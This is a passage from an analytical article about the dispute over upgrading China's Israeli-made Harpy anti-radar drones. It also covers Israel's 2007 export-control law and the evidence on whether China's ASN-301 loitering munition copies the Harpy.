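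Israel therefore probably kept the parts. PINR's article came out almost three months before the agreement, and the sanctions and the cancelled trip show that the dispute was still going on in May. But the Haaretz report describes only a proposal, and none of these sources reports where the parts ended up. Compensation would not prove that Israel kept them either, because China could also have claimed it for an upgrade it never received. The amount of any compensation is unknown. The $350 million often cited in articles about the Harpy was for the Phalcon.

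### China's response

China directed its strongest public criticism at Washington. Tang Jiaxuan, its senior foreign-policy official, called outside interference "groundless and unreasonable" during a visit to Israel in December 2004. HeraldNet's *China angry at U.S. in weapons deal* (2004) described this as the clearest sign of Chinese displeasure so far. In February a Chinese diplomat in Tel Aviv said China was not satisfied but had chosen to keep quiet because it had learned from the Phalcon affair that the Israeli government was not solely to blame. Unofficial Chinese sources, however, threatened sanctions against Israeli companies if the upgrade did not go ahead.

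Shichor suggests that China reacted with restraint because the upgrade was a small deal, China still had most of its Harpys, and Jiang had not received a personal promise about them as he had about the Phalcon. Shichor also expected China to develop its own version soon, if it had not already. In August 2005 a Chinese minister, Zhao Qizheng, said only that China was "sorry about Israel's decision", according to SpaceWar's *Israel US Resolve Row Over China Arms Deal*.

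### Israel's new export controls

Until 2006 the same unit of Israel's defence ministry promoted arms exports and licensed them. Other ministries had little say and sometimes learned of a licence only after the decision. According to Evron, American officials blamed this arrangement for both the Phalcon and the Harpy disputes because it put the defence industry's interests ahead of diplomatic ones.

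Israel moved licensing to a separate directorate in 2006 and passed the Defense Export Control Law in 2007. The law gave the foreign and trade ministries a formal role and required licences for more activities. It also adopted the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, which Israel had not joined. Evron calls the law an outcome of the American demands, and reports from 2005 support this. The Forward wrote that autumn that the Pentagon was withholding full military cooperation until Israel took several steps, including new export legislation. Defense Industry Daily's *Follow-Up* describes a gradual return to technology sharing.

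Arms sales to China stopped, and the restrictions went further than the law required. Evron reports that Israel's defence ministry, anxious to avoid another dispute, blocked some exports that the United States allowed. One ban kept Israeli companies from supplying security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, though other Western companies took part. Shichor, however, writes that the United States had reportedly blocked Israeli defence companies from bidding for Olympic security work six months before the Harpy crisis began.

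## Chinese weapons that resemble the Harpy

China's ASN-301 looks almost the same as the Harpy. Chinese engineers were probably working on their own weapon years before the United States blocked the upgrade, though many accounts say they copied the Israeli drone after that. How much they took from the Harpy is uncertain.

### The ASN-301

The ASN-301 has a triangular "delta" wing and a rear propeller, and a truck carries six in launch containers. Most published figures for the drone come from the China National Aero-Technology Import & Export Corporation (CATIC), the sales arm of the state aircraft maker AVIC. Rojkes Dombe (2017), in *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*, compares CATIC's figures with the Harpy's, and Army Recognition's *Defense Industry of China unveils ASN-301 anti-radiation UAS Unmanned Aerial System* (2017) adds the wingspan. Some of the Harpy figures below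 come from Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Development and prospect of anti-radiation unmanned aerial vehicles*. The lead author, Zhu Xiaoping, was the ASN-301's chief designer.

| | ASN-301 | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 135 kg | 114–135 kg |
| Length | 2.5 m | 2.6–2.7 m |
| Wingspan | 2.2 m | 2.1 m |
| Top speed | 220 km/h | 180–250 km/h |
| Endurance | 4 hours | 5–6 hours |
| Range | 280–288 km | 200–500 km |
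| Radar frequencies | 2–16 GHz | 2–18 GHz |
| Drones per launcher | 6 | 18 |

The ASN-301 may not be faster than the Harpy. Rojkes Dombe gives the Harpy a top speed of 180 km/h, but Zhu and colleagues list the Harpy's maximum speed as 250 km/h and its cruising speed as 200 km/h, so 180 km/h could be a cruising speed. The ASN-301's range of 288 km is probably the distance to its loitering area, as the Harpy's is, since the ASN-301 could fly that far at top speed and still circle for more than two and a half hours.

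According to CATIC, the seeker can pick up a radar from 25 km away, so the crew needs a rough idea of where to send the drone. CATIC also says the drone can target up to eight preset radars. Since each drone can attack only once, this presumably means that the crew can store up to eight radars, or types of radar, before launch. A laser fuse sets off the warhead close to the target, scattering 7,000 fragments that are destructive out to 20 m.

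Army Recognition wrote in 2017 that the ASN-301 could work fully autonomously or under a remote operator. The original Harpy did not offer this choice. But the CATIC figures that Rojkes Dombe reproduces do not include a datalink. Army Recognition's later article *China Tests ASN-301 Anti-Radar Drone Raising New Threats* says only that some variants may have one.

### Public appearances

CATIC first showed the ASN-301 as a scale model at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2017. Pictures of similar launch trucks had already appeared on Chinese websites. On 30 July that year the drone took part in a military parade at Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia. Xinhua's *China displays electronic warfare equipment at Army Day parade* (2017) mentions drones that could "paralyze and suppress" warning and command systems but doesn't name the types. AIN's *China Shows New Fighters, Missiles and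 Drones* (2017) identifies the ASN-301. A profile of its designers on the Chinese news site Huanqiu also identifies it, and says the parade included 40 drones of three types: one for jamming communications, one for jamming radars, and the ASN-301.

The Chinese armed forces probably had the weapon in service by then, since AIN notes that they do not usually parade equipment they are still testing. The trade magazine ADT (2023) wrote that the Chinese military fielded a "facsimile of the Harpy" on a six-wheeled truck. Air Recognition's *China exhibits advanced drones in military parade*, apparently about the Beijing parade of October 2019, also includes the ASN-301.

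The drone appeared at an arms fair in Riyadh in February 2024. Army Recognition's *China Unveils ASN-301 Loitering Munition Similar to Iranian Shahed-136 and Israeli Harpy* called it China's latest, although the Abu Dhabi model had appeared seven years earlier. Iran's Shahed-136 has a similar shape, but its users mainly send it against fixed targets chosen before launch. In November 2024, Army Recognition's *China boosts combat power with ASN-301 loitering munition launcher vehicle* reported a new army truck that carries six ASN-301s.

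Chinese state television, CCTV, has shown at least one live firing and probably two. It reported one on 27 October, almost certainly in 2025, since Army Recognition's article on the footage dates from that year. The unit that fired belonged to the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations against Taiwan. Army Recognition says the film confirmed that the ASN-301 had entered front-line service. Mandal is more careful in *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise*, noting that CCTV did not name the weapon and that it might be an updated ASN-301 that would soon enter service. Mandal's reading fits the earlier evidence better, because China paraded the ASN-301 in 2017 and is unlikely to have waited until 2025 to put it into service, though an improved version might have been new then.

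The other film is harder to date. Business Insider's *China showed off how it fires Shahed-like drones* describes two trucks firing ASN-301s in a desert and a drone diving into what looked like a mock airfield. CCTV called it training for newly recruited drone operators. CCTV aired the film on a Sunday, so it was probably separate from the broadcast of 27 October 2025, a Monday.

### Other names, and exports

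Some writers also call the ASN-301 the JWS-01. UAS Vision's *China's Replica of Original Shahed-136 Drone Bought from Israel* uses both names for the same drone, although the second name could suggest an earlier Chinese copy. Chinese engineers flew prototypes from 2001, and these may have differed from the model that CATIC offered for export in 2017.

Norinco, another Chinese state arms company, sells a similar drone called the FL-300A. Wikipedia's *Feilong (loitering munition)* treats this as a second name for the ASN-301, but it gives a weight of 135 to 200 kg, so there may be more than one version. It also mentions an FL-300D with a reported range of 1,000 km. Sputnik International (2025) described a demonstration in which a Chinese company used FL-300As against a mock enemy's radars. A spokesman said the drone could wait over enemy territory hundreds of kilometres away and strike once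 a radar came on.

China has no documented foreign sales of the ASN-301, despite the displays in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. After the drone appeared in a promotional video at a Chinese air show in 2024, UAS Vision found no confirmed export contract. Army Recognition's article on the 2025 firing still discusses exports as something China might authorise.

### Did China copy the Harpy?

China had the chance to copy the Harpy, since it owned several dozen, all delivered by 1999 according to SIPRI, two years before the Chinese drone's first test flight. Rojkes Dombe reports that Janes judged that the ASN-301 seemed to be a "near-copy". AIN states as a fact that China reverse-engineered the Harpy, but it offers no evidence beyond the purchase.

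The Chinese weapons closely resemble the Harpy, but several countries had used the same shape before China did. Zhu and colleagues list six anti-radar drones with a delta wing, a rear propeller and side-force panels, which are small surfaces that steady the drone in its dive. The six are the Harpy, two competing designs for the German DAR programme, the French Marula, and the South African Raki and Lark. They all weigh 120 to 135 kg, have wingspans of 2.0 to 2.3 m and take off from a box with a rocket booster.

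By some measures the ASN-301 is closer to the Marula than to the Harpy. Zhu and colleagues list the French drone with a weight of 135 kg, a top speed of 220 km/h and a frequency band of 2–16 GHz, the same figures CATIC gives for the ASN-301. There is no sign that China ever had a Marula, so the match is probably a coincidence. But it is a reason not to read much into the Harpy and the ASN-301 having the same weight.

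The Harpy may itself draw heavily on the German design. According to Zhu and colleagues, Israel's armed forces decided to use the DAR as the platform for their own weapon. Germany chose Dornier to lead full development in 1989, decided in 1992 not to buy the drone, and finished development in 1993 without putting it into production. The Dornier version was 2.3 m long and weighed 120 kg. Zhang and Dong (2025) give the same figures in *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*. If this history is right, a Chinese team could have taken the basic layout from Germany instead of Israel.

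This account calls for caution, though, because Zhu has an interest in presenting the shape as common property, and the review relies on a 2006 article in a Chinese missile journal for this part of the history. Israel would also have had to work from an earlier German prototype, since IAI first tested the Harpy in 1989, the year full development of the DAR began. UAS Vision names a South African drone, the ARD-10, as another forerunner of the Harpy. It may be one of the two South African drones that Zhu and colleagues list, though they do not use that name.

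Taiwan's Chien Hsiang looks much like the Harpy, although a reported sale of Harpys to Taiwan is unconfirmed. Taiwan's main military research institute exhibited the production-ready version in August 2019, on a trailer with 12 canisters. Wong, in *TADTE 2019*, describes a delta wing with full-span control surfaces, rudders at the wingtips and two retractable side-force panels on each side. Mandal's description of the drone that China fired in 2025 is almost identical. Taiwan's engineers may have worked from photographs and published descriptions, or from an actual Harpy if the reported sale took place. ADT reports that Taiwan planned to make 104 Chien Hsiangs for $2.54 billion. That is more than $24 million each, so the budget presumably covered much more than the drones.

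All of this concerns the airframe, and photographs cannot show whether China also copied the seeker, the radar library or the software. CATIC gives an upper frequency limit of 16 GHz, slightly below the Harpy's published limit of 18 GHz. China may have built a different seeker, or CATIC may have given a cautious figure for an export model. There are no comparable Harpy figures for the 25 km detection range or the eight preset targets.

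Similar behaviour in flight would not settle the question either. Zhu and colleagues write that anti-radar drones in general break off the dive if the radar switches off, as the Harpy does, but continue towards the radar's stored position if they are already below a safe height. Every designer of such a weapon has to deal with radars that switch off, so a Chinese team could have written similar software without seeing Israel's.

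The best evidence of separate Chinese work is the engine. Huanqiu reports that the first test flight, in 2001, failed because the team could not get the engine it had planned to use and the substitute was too weak. The designers then chose a foreign engine, but the exporting country withdrew the licence, so they developed their own. The first flight with it lasted seven minutes. A team that had copied the Harpy's airframe would still have needed an engine, so this does not show that the rest of the design was original.

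Zhu told Huanqiu that the team had worked independently and started "from a blank sheet". The flattering profile never mentions the Harpy. Zhu's claim is hard to accept in full. The project was a national priority, and Chinese troops were exercising with Harpys by 2002, so the designers of a Chinese equivalent would very likely have had access to one. But China has never admitted copying the weapon, and no design documents are public. The engineers most likely borrowed heavily from the Harpy's airframe and developed at least the engine themselves. How much of the seeker is Israeli in origin is unknown.

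### Did the blocked upgrade cause it?

UAS Vision and Wikipedia present the copying as China's response to the blocked upgrade, but neither quotes a Chinese official or engineer on the motive. UAS Vision adds that China began copying after Israel returned the drones unmodified, although Israel probably kept the parts.

The designers' own dates contradict this. Zhu and his wife, Zhou Zhou, a fellow designer of the drone, were about to leave for jobs in Shanghai in 1997 when the head of their university in Xi'an offered them the anti-radar drone project to persuade them to stay. After the failure in 2001, a second round of test flights was due in spring 2003. The SARS epidemic delayed it until the autumn, and then the control system had problems. The drone met all its performance targets on 24 December 2004, nine days after Israeli television made the Harpy dispute public and almost eight months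 before Israel and the United States signed their agreement.

The blocked upgrade therefore did not cause China to start the project. Zhu and Zhou might want to make their work look older and more independent than it was, but the start date would have to be wrong by about seven years for the upgrade to be the cause. Their account also fits Shichor's remark in 2005 that China might already have its own version.

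The early start does not rule out copying. If China signed the Harpy contract in 1994, it may have bought the drones partly to help its own designers, although it would have needed only a few for that. If it ordered them in 1998, as SIPRI estimates, the Chinese project was already under way, but the engineers could still have examined the Israeli drones before the first test flight of their own.

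The designers say foreign restrictions influenced the project, but the one they describe in detail is the withdrawal of the engine licence, which came before the upgrade dispute. The dispute may still have led China to buy the new drone sooner, or in larger numbers, because it could no longer count on Israel to maintain its Harpys. No production start date is public to test this against, and the ASN-301 did not appear at an arms fair until more than 12 years after it had met its targets.
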